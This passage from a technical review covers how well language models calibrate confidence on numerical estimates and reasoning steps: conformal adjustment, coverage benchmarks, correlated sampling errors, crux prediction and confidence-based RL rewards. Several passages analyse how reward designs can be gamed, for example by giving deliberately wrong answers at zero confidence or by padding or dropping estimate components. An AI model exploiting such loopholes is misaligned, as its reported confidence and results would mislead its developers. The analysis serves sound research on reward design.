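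3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position k, where k is the desired coverage × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that score.

Suppose there are 19 questions and the target is 90%, so k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. Twelve ranges contain the answer, four miss by one power of ten, two miss by two and one misses by four. The 18th smallest score is 2, so the model's ranges are widened by two powers of ten at each end. If its range for the number of doses the region's clinics gave out is 10⁵ to 10⁶, the adjusted range is 10³ to 10⁸.

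The method works because a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th-lowest old score. This guarantee holds however bad the original ranges were, but only if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones.

After the adjustment, coverage was close to the requested level for all three models. Very wide ranges could achieve that by themselves, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range:

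score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the answer

Here α is the permitted share of misses, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence. At that level, a range two powers of ten wide that misses by one power of ten scores 2 + 200 = 202, and lower scores are better. The adjustment reduced the average score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, so the gain in coverage outweighed the added width.

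But the adjustment widens every range by the same amount, whether the estimate is well-founded or a wild guess, so the ranges keep their order from narrowest to widest. It corrects the model's average confidence but doesn't show which estimates deserve more doubt. Using it on the components of an estimate would also require a collection of similar components with known values.

### Newer models and other quantities

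More recent models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often (79.1%), followed by those of Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2's ranges contained it least often (61.5%).

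The models did worst on large quantities, as people had. Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of the answers when the true value was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000. All the models gave wider ranges, relative to the true value, when their estimates were further off. The width of a range is therefore some indication of which questions are hard for a model, but it doesn't show which part of a question is hard.

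*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs (2026)* reports a far larger shortfall. Across models from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families, 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the target. Longer reasoning widened the ranges but did not significantly improve coverage across the pooled models. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, but peaked at medium effort for GPT-5.1.

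A model may have already seen the answers to both Fermi questions and news questions. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by using 178 statistics computed from large datasets on health, company finance and salaries. Many of these statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, describe an arbitrary group. GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two Llama 3.1 models had to give a full probability distribution for each statistic.

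For comparison, they estimated each statistic from a few randomly chosen records. The models' estimates were about as accurate as those from five records. o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Against 30-record estimates, the shares were 38%, 51% and 9%. Using o4-mini's estimates as a starting point and combining them with five records was more accurate than using the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three areas.

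The models' confidence was a less dependable guide to accuracy. Estimates with narrower distributions tended to be more accurate for health statistics, but not reliably so for finance and salaries. Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the distribution made no important difference.

### Thirty answers with the same error

If a model's ranges are too narrow, sampling many answers and measuring their spread might seem a better way to find its doubts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested the idea on 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions. The answers came from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, working in teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model. For each answer, the researchers took the error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

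error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + the deviation of this answer

All of a model's answers to a question share its usual error on that question. This shared part accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance in errors. Averaging can reduce only the rest. If the total variance is 1, with 0.906 shared and 0.094 from deviations between answers, averaging 30 answers shrinks the 0.094 to 0.003 and leaves the 0.906 untouched. By a standard formula for correlated samples, 30 such answers are worth

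30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent ones.

Teams of 30 reduced the average error of a single answer by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers had fallen at random on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The answers agreed far more closely than their accuracy justified. In teams of five, the middle half of the answers typically spanned a factor of about 1.6, while the median answer in the study was wrong by a factor of about 72. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models increased the typical spread from a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, but changed the error of the team's answer by about 1% at most. A user who saw the more scattered answers would think the model was less sure, although its combined answer was about as accurate.

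A component can therefore be badly wrong even when every attempt agrees on it. Suppose the region had 1,100 clinics, but a model recalls 110 every time. Its guesses for the days open and the doses per day vary a little, so its totals range from 250,000 to 400,000. The true total is over 3 million. Anyone who used the spread of each component to decide what to check would look at the doses per day and miss the error in the number of clinics, which is the same in every attempt.

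This example extrapolates from the evidence, because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in total estimates, not in their factors. Models tended to give answers too close to a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, but this explained a median of only 17% of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of it.

The results also count against the more optimistic part of the perception-tunnel hypothesis. If each attempt covered a different range of possibilities, repeated answers should scatter around the truth, but in this study they mostly clustered around the same wrong value. However, the two studies used different models and asked for different things, so this isn't a direct refutation.

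Discussion also left the shared error essentially unchanged. After two further rounds in which the copies read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the total error was 2.1% lower than for a single answer. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' did at least as well. Near-unanimity after this kind of discussion does not show that the copies have resolved their doubts correctly.

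Different models also tend to make similar mistakes. Their errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after removing their shared bias towards a million. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model.

The tests mostly used small models with extended reasoning switched off, and one of the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. Attempts by models that reason at length or look up each component could share much less error.

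### Can a model predict where its attempts will disagree?

In forecasting, a crux is a sub-question on which a model's attempts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. Comparing many sampled attempts can reveal cruxes but takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful if the model could name them beforehand. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 games in the US college basketball tournament.

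They first had a model write three scouting reports on every team, each from a different point of view. GPT-5.4-nano then forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other. To discover the cruxes, the model compared each of the 36 pairs of attempts per game and named the factual questions on which the two disagreed. To predict the cruxes, the same model read all six reports, but no forecasts, and listed the uncertain facts that would divide reasonable analysts and decide the winner.

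The researchers drew up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those that the same evidence would settle. They measured overlap as the share of groups that contain both predicted and discovered cruxes. A crux that matches no other forms its own group and can't count as shared, so they set a baseline by keeping the groups fixed and shuffling the labels "predicted" and "discovered". With 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing one of each after shuffling.

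| Comparison with the discovered cruxes | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Taken from one attempt, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Predicted, 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Taken from one attempt, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the shuffled-label baseline in 55 of the 59 games. That baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so the result means that the two lists were about noticeably different things. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The result doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing cruxes at random.

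Some of the gap was due to wording. It shrank by about a third when the researchers asked for more specific predictions, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed near 17%. Three open-weight models showed a result in the same direction. Models were also little or no better at predicting where their own forecasts would disagree than where a different model's would. This gives little support to the idea that models have special insight into their own doubts.

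Reading cruxes from a single attempt was a better guide than predicting them. In basketball, the cruxes from one attempt matched 28.6% of the discovered ones, compared with 37.8% after shuffling, so they were an incomplete sample. On Metaculus, they did about as well as the baseline. In basketball, the median number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two attempts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off.

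The method has several limits. The models that named the cruxes were small. The scouting reports varied between attempts at the same game, so some disagreements came from the reports rather than from the model's own uncertainty. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen the search results used for the forecasts. An automatic scorer decided which cruxes matched, and every crux counted equally, however much it would have changed the forecast. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether knowing the cruxes helps a person forecast better.

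Comparing attempts also misses any mistake that they all share, such as the figure of 110 clinics.

### Cruxes that move a market

A sub-question can be useful even if a model's attempts at it give the same answer. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a sub-question, or crux, by how much its answer changes the price in a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. For each of 293 questions, eight models each proposed one crux to be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model determined when each crux was settled, and the researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after it.

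If the price goes from p to p′, the crux scores

p′ × log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)) bits.

A move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029 bits, and a price that doesn't move scores 0. Prices also move for other reasons, so Reber and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that picks a random time within the period. They report that the best model averaged 0.016 bits, about the score of a move from 50% to 57%, and the baseline averaged 0.007 bits, about the score of a move from 50% to 55%.

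Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored only slightly better than the random times, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the random times. Scores rose strongly with general ability (correlation 0.90). On average, cruxes from the better models also improved other forecasters' predictions, so the measure seems to reflect how useful the cruxes are.

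The two studies of cruxes measure different things. A model could do well on CruxBench by naming a fact that matters to the market but about which its own attempts never disagree, and do badly by correctly naming a point of disagreement that doesn't affect the price. Comparing attempts is therefore more relevant to finding what a model is unsure about. The market test comes closer to measuring the value of the information, which makes it more useful for deciding what to investigate.

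### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Simply telling a model to break a forecast down seems to do little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions with GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to split the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and a prompt to make a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008, but neither change was statistically significant. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating an initial probability with each piece of evidence, worsened the score by a statistically significant 0.030.

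Fortuna and Bertalanič had models answer Fermi questions by listing the factors of an estimate and leaving the multiplication to a program. The average error rose by about half a power of ten, and the share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They conclude that correct arithmetic does not help when the model has chosen the wrong factors, and that a product of several bad guesses can be further off than one bad guess. In teams of five different models, giving each model its own template for splitting the problem reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods.

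Splitting a question looks more promising when it guides research. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) split each of 500 forecasting questions into three to five sub-questions and had AI agents research them on the web. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain may come from the additional research rather than from the splitting. The agents also researched the sub-questions two days later than the original questions, when more news was available.

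In September 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, proposed splitting the evidence instead of the question. The model first gives a starting probability for each possible answer, unless past data can supply one. It then sees one piece of evidence at a time and rates how strongly that piece supports each answer. A fixed formula converts the ratings into likelihoods, L, and combines them:

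final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose a model starts 60% sure that February 1900 had 29 days, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It rates a calendar from that year as 20 times as likely if the month had 28 days, and a magazine article as twice as likely if it had 29. The odds of 29 days become 1.5 × (1 ÷ 20) × 2 = 0.15, or a probability of 13%. Without the calendar, the probability would be 75%, so a reader can see that the low estimate depends almost entirely on the calendar.

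The formula treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so two articles based on the same report would count twice. To prevent this, LEAP groups evidence from a common source and keeps one piece from each group. It can also repeat a rating several times and give the evidence less weight if the ratings disagree. Given the same evidence, LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that read it all at once and wrote a forecast.

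LEAP succeeded where the Bayesian prompt failed, which may be because LEAP does the updating with a formula, while the prompt had the model do it in its own text. The models also differed, so it is unclear how much the formula matters. The calculator test shows that taking the combining step away from the model doesn't help if the inputs are bad.

### Confidence in the total and confidence in the parts

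None of these studies checks whether a model's confidence in each component of an estimate is justified. FermiEval, *QuantSightBench*, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* and OpenEstimate ask for a range or distribution only for the total. Schoenegger and colleagues and Bosse and colleagues scored the probability of the final outcome. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how confident they were in the total, and Henrion and colleagues asked how difficult the components were.

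Two of the methods provide a measure for individual parts. Reber and colleagues identified the sub-questions on which attempts disagreed, but didn't check which side was right or ask the model how sure it was. Chen and colleagues got a rating for each piece of evidence, but judged the method by its final forecasts. LEAP also measures how much the forecast depends on a piece of evidence, which is different from how likely the model is to have read it correctly.

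Good ranges for totals wouldn't show that a model can tell which components it is unsure about, because errors in the components can cancel. A model that puts the number of clinics ten times too low and the doses per day ten times too high will get the total right. Its range for the total could pass every test described here even if its ranges for both components missed the true values.

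## Training models to report confidence step by step

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. Several research groups have changed the reward so that it also depends on confidence. Most score only the confidence in the final answer, but a few have trained models to estimate their confidence at points along the reasoning.

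### A reward for honest confidence

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the table gives the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

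| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report gets the highest average reward. That reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

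Other rewards for calibration can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward were only the squared-error penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw, even if the model also gets 1 for a right answer. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right and the model honestly reported that, its average reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

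Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with the standard reward.

| Training data and test | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, RLCR | AUROC, standard | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, new questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
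| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, three mathematics datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The reward mattered much more than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the conventionally trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. However, HotpotQA was a favourable test because the researchers had removed necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A model can learn to notice missing evidence more easily than to doubt a false rule about leap years.

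### Why the final answer can't settle the steps

RLCR produces one confidence score for the whole answer. Suppose a developer wants a score for each step, and multiplies them to get the q in the reward. If a model reports 0.9 for the first of two steps and 0.6 for the second, q is 0.54. Swapping the two scores doesn't change q, so it doesn't change the reward either, whether the answer is right or wrong. Using the lowest score as q doesn't help, since it is 0.6 in either order.

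Labeling each step right or wrong would show which step deserved the lower confidence. If the first step is right and the second is wrong, reports of 0.9 and 0.6 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.36, which total 0.37. Swapping the reports to 0.6 and 0.9 gives squared errors of 0.16 and 0.81, which total 0.97. Rollouts can also help when nobody has labeled the steps. If the first step is right and the answer depends on both steps, rollouts that start just after the first step should succeed about 60% of the time if the second step is the doubtful one, and about 90% of the time if the first was.

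Final answers do provide some indirect evidence about individual steps when a model trains on many problems. If solutions that apply the leap-year rule to century years fail more often than other solutions with similar arithmetic, reporting lower confidence in the steps that apply the rule will predict the outcomes better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a model can learn step-level confidence from this evidence. They had Qwen3-4B reason privately, then write a solution as a series of claims, each with a confidence and a reason for any doubt. They combined the confidences into one number and rewarded it much as RLCR does.

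One version multiplied the confidences, which can leave every claim overconfident. If a wrong solution has ten claims at 80% each, the product is 11%, which is suitably low for the solution even though no single claim looks doubtful. The other version took the minimum, so at least one claim must fall to 11% to produce the same result.

They tested both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with GPT-5 as the judge of each claim.

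| Training | AUROC, claims | Calibration error, claims | AUROC, whole solutions | Calibration error, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Product | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Minimum | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.863 | 0.220 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the claim scores, and the minimum worked better for claims. But the AUROC pools claims from all problems, and the researchers note that confidences within a solution tended to rise and fall together. A wrong solution often contains several wrong claims, so a model could get much of this improvement by lowering its confidence in every claim of a doubtful solution. Comparing right and wrong claims within the same solution would show whether the model had learned to identify the wrong ones.

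Wu and colleagues also examined the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict the reward at every token. The predicted reward fell when the reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. In the clinic solution, it would drop at "Wait, 1900 was a century year" but not at the leap-year step.

### Learning the chance of success from each point

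Han, Li and colleagues (2025) present a method called FineCE in *Mind the Generation Process*. Each of its confidence labels is the share of correct answers among 30 rollouts from one point in a solution. To save computation, the researchers grouped similar partial solutions and sampled rollouts from one in each group.

The researchers fine-tuned the model, without a reward, to write the label when shown the problem and the partial solution. Its "step confidence" is therefore an estimate of the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct answer.

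On school arithmetic, the trained models were better at ranking partial solutions by how likely they were to succeed than models that were only prompted to state their confidence at each step. These results are averaged over positions in the solution.

| Model | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, FineCE | Calibration error, prompted | Calibration error, FineCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.571 | 0.781 | 0.211 | 0.067 |
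| Llama3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.727 | 0.283 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.192 | 0.107 |

The AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.74 after the first paragraph. This is useful for deciding early whether to abandon an attempt, but a model could reach these values largely by recognising hard problems.

The labels are specific to the model that produced the rollouts. When Han and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B on each other's arithmetic labels, calibration was much worse than when each model trained on its own, probably because the two models' arithmetic accuracy differs greatly. The method also needs questions with definite answers. On open-ended questions, the trained model's confidence differed from GPT-4's scores by 66 percentage points on average.

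*CALIBER* trains confidence at only two points, before the reasoning and after the answer, but it shows why different points need different targets. Suppose a model gets six of eight attempts at a problem right. Before it starts reasoning, the best estimate for every attempt is 0.75, so the first confidence is trained toward that value. The target for the second confidence is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. The total reward combines a reward for a right answer with a squared-error term for each of the two confidences.

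Training a 7-billion-parameter model to report its confidence before and after reasoning reduced its calibration error on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The change between the two confidences shows whether the reasoning made the model more or less sure. The same principle could apply at every step, but calculating the reward would then require an estimate of the success rate from each step.

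### Widening the gap between good and bad prefixes

In April 2026, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, proposed a reward that only compares prefixes with one another. They cut a chain of thought at several lengths, forced the model to answer at once, and repeated this to estimate how often it would be right. A probe on the model's activations gave a confidence at each cut. The reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus:

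bonus = 0.1 × (average confidence at good prefixes − average confidence at bad prefixes)

A prefix is good if at least half of the forced answers are right. Suppose the forced answers at four cuts are right 10%, 30%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the probe gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The probe averages 0.75 on the good prefixes and 0.45 on the bad ones, so the bonus is 0.03.

The bonus alone wouldn't produce calibrated probabilities, because it is largest when every good prefix gets 1 and every bad one gets 0, whereas a prefix from which 60% of forced answers are right should get 0.6. The probe learns such values separately, from the forced answers. The reward changes how the model reasons, favouring chains of thought in which the probe's scores separate good prefixes from bad ones, but it doesn't train the probe directly.

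The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These are its average results on five mathematics tests:

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 |
| Standard reward | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Stated | 61.0% | 0.189 |
| Confidence margin | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 |

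RLCR did poorly partly because its stated confidence was compared with a probe's. A fairer test used a probe in every condition and changed only the reward. On AIME 2025, the calibration error was 0.317 with a squared-error penalty at the end of the reasoning, 0.171 with the same penalty at every cut, and 0.123 with the margin. Supervising intermediate points therefore helped even without the margin.

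Wang and colleagues describe the method as widening the confidence gap between correct and incorrect steps, but the labels measure whether the model gets the right answer when forced to answer after each step. In the clinic solution, the first line's claim that "January and March have 62 days" is true, but an answer forced at that point would often be wrong because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. Low confidence there would reflect an unfinished solution rather than a mistake. The confidence also comes from a probe, so the model still doesn't state which steps it doubts.

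On AIME 2025, standard training made the model write far fewer self-corrections, while after margin training it corrected itself, hedged and admitted ignorance about as often as before.

### One score for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, have the model state two confidences after solving a problem, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning as a whole (r). They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

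- 0.4 × (a − r)² if the answer is right
- 0.15 × r² if the answer is wrong

If a model reports a confidence of 0.9 in its answer and 0.6 in its reasoning, it scores 0.99 − 0.036 = 0.954 when the answer is right and −0.81 − 0.054 = −0.864 when it is wrong. This scoring is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer when the model reports low confidence in the reasoning behind it.

However, this reward does not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting about 0.57 for the answer and 0.46 for the reasoning. It could therefore maximise its average reward by estimating its confidence in the answer and using a fixed rule to calculate the number for the reasoning. The reward also slightly favours understating confidence in the answer.

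The method still improved on RLCR in the researchers' tests. They trained three models on mathematics, and the gains were clearest for Qwen3-8B. On six datasets outside mathematics, that model's accuracy was 51.6% with the method and 51.0% with RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.17 rather than 0.22, and its AUROC was 0.69 rather than 0.66. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error outside mathematics fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but the AUROC was 0.54 with both methods.

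As a control, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores among its answers, which keeps the same mix of scores but removes any link to particular questions. Outside mathematics, the calibration error was 0.19 with the shuffled scores, 0.16 with the real ones, and 0.50 for a model trained with the standard reward. So most of the drop from 0.50 came from lower confidence overall, and only a little came from giving lower scores to the answers more likely to be wrong.

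They also used a language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The calibration of the reasoning score improved more than it did under RLCR, though they warn that such judges make mistakes. Even a reliable score would cover the whole chain, so it couldn't point a reader to step 2 of the clinic solution.

### A marker for doubt, and unprompted checking

A model could also flag doubt at the moment it arises. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, released in April, trained a model to write a special "uncertain" marker whenever it was unsure of a fact. A program could then stop the model and look the fact up. There are four basic rewards:

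| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is 7p − 2 without a marker and 3.5p with one, so the marker increases the average reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker's position doesn't affect the reward. A model that wrote it after "January and March have 62 days" would get the same reward as one that wrote it after the leap-year line. Guo and colleagues found first markers throughout the responses, not just at the end, but didn't compare their positions with labelled errors.

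Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. In a separate test, the system used a probe to decide when to act on a marker and flagged 88.2% of wrong answers for a search, compared with 15.1% before training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly written answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. The researchers graded only that line, and accuracy among responses that had one was about 30% before training and 29% after. The gain may therefore have come entirely from finishing answers in the required form.

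Guo and colleagues trained a second version to state its confidence at the end, with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy hardly changed.

Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned small models to state a confidence after their answer. The target confidence was the share of ten attempts at the problem that were correct, and only the words stating the confidence counted toward the training loss. Llama-3.2-3B still began to write phrases like "let me double-check" before answering. It checked its work in 20% of its solutions to school arithmetic problems, up from under 1.5%, and did so mostly when its confidence was low.

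The model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on those problems and from 41.2% to 56.6% on competition mathematics, which it hadn't trained on. With random confidence labels, arithmetic accuracy was 2.1 points lower and the solutions were shorter, so the correct labels contributed. But training with random labels still cut the calibration error from 0.21 to about 0.11, which also suggests that calibration error can fall without the model having any insight into its own uncertainty.

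This is some of the better evidence that a model can connect doubt with what it does next. It doesn't show that the model checks the right step, because the labels describe the difficulty of the whole problem.

### Accuracy and transfer to new subjects

In theory, a model can achieve the best possible behaviour under RLCR's reward without giving up accuracy for calibration. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, during training, the changes to a model's weights that raise accuracy can conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the reward for a right answer only to the words of the solution, and the reward for calibration only to the words that state the confidence. With this method, accuracy in mathematics and programming matched that of standard training.

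The loss in accuracy varies a good deal. For a Llama model in Lee and Lee's tests, average accuracy in mathematics was 59.5% with the standard reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. In Han and colleagues' detailed results for FineCE, accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 72.8% to 61.7% for Llama3.1-8B and from 83.6% to 73.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, although they say the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. On their other five datasets, the largest loss was 6.2 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on common-sense questions, and no other loss exceeded 2.2 points. Damani and colleagues improved RLCR's calibration in mathematics by first fine-tuning the model on examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%.

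*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to having models write their confidence as text. Models tend to use only a handful of numbers, and training can adjust those numbers only through a single reward for the whole response. The paper replaces the written number with an output whose error can be used to adjust the model's weights directly, as in ordinary supervised training. This method had the best accuracy and calibration of those the paper compared in mathematics and programming.

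Calibration transfers to new subjects only in part. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets. It also remained overconfident on those datasets, where its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%. Wu and colleagues trained a version of their model on mathematics to state one confidence per answer. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, although it got only about 6% of the questions right. These tests all concern final answers, and it is still unknown whether training on the steps of mathematics problems would improve step reports in, say, history or medicine.

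### A reward for each component of an estimate

Detailed confidence reports may be easier to train on numerical estimates than on chains of thought, because each component of an estimate has a true value that someone can look up. No published study seems to have trained a model this way. In related work, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to predicted distributions for numbers. The proposal below combines the methods above.

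The model would break an estimate into components, give a 90% range for each, and leave a program to combine them. The reward would use the Winkler score, with which Epstein and colleagues judged ranges for Fermi estimates. Qin and Andriushchenko apply this score to logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate, and the same version suits components of very different sizes:

score = log(U ÷ L) + 20 × distance by which the range misses the true value, in logs

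L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, and lower scores are better. The factor of 20 means a model gets its best expected score by reporting an honest 90% range. Raising U slightly adds that amount to the score because the range is wider, but subtracts 20 times that amount whenever the true value lies above the range. Raising U therefore improves the expected score until the chance of the true value lying above it falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies to lowering L, so the best range leaves 5% on each side and 90% in between.

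The table uses the regional estimate of doses again, with a model that recalls 110 clinics when there were 1,100. Logs are base 10.

| Quantity | Stated range | True value | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 100 to 121 | 1,100 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 19.3 |
| Days open | 160 to 360 | 240 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Doses per day | 4 to 36 | 12 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Total doses | 98,000 to 1,026,000 | 3,168,000 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 10.8 |

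The total's score of 10.8 shows that something is wrong, but the score would be the same if the error were in the doses per day. The component scores show that the error is in the number of clinics. A range of 50 to 2,000 clinics would have scored 1.6, so training would push the model towards giving a wide range when it is uncertain about a number.

The squared error of a stated probability could replace the Winkler score for a yes-or-no component, such as whether February had 29 days. The choice of scoring rule can matter even among rules that reward honest probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasting models with several such rules and tested them on 965 questions. Training on the squared error gave the best AUROC, and training on a logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error. Some models also wrote about seven times as much as others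 during training.

A developer would have to close several loopholes. If the reward were the average score over components, the model could improve it by adding trivial ones, such as the number of days in a week. If the reward were the sum, the model could leave out difficult ones. The simplest remedy is to specify the list of components in each training problem. The problem should also set the components' weights. If they were weighted by their share of the total's variance, the model could reduce the weight of a doubtful component by stating a narrow range for it.

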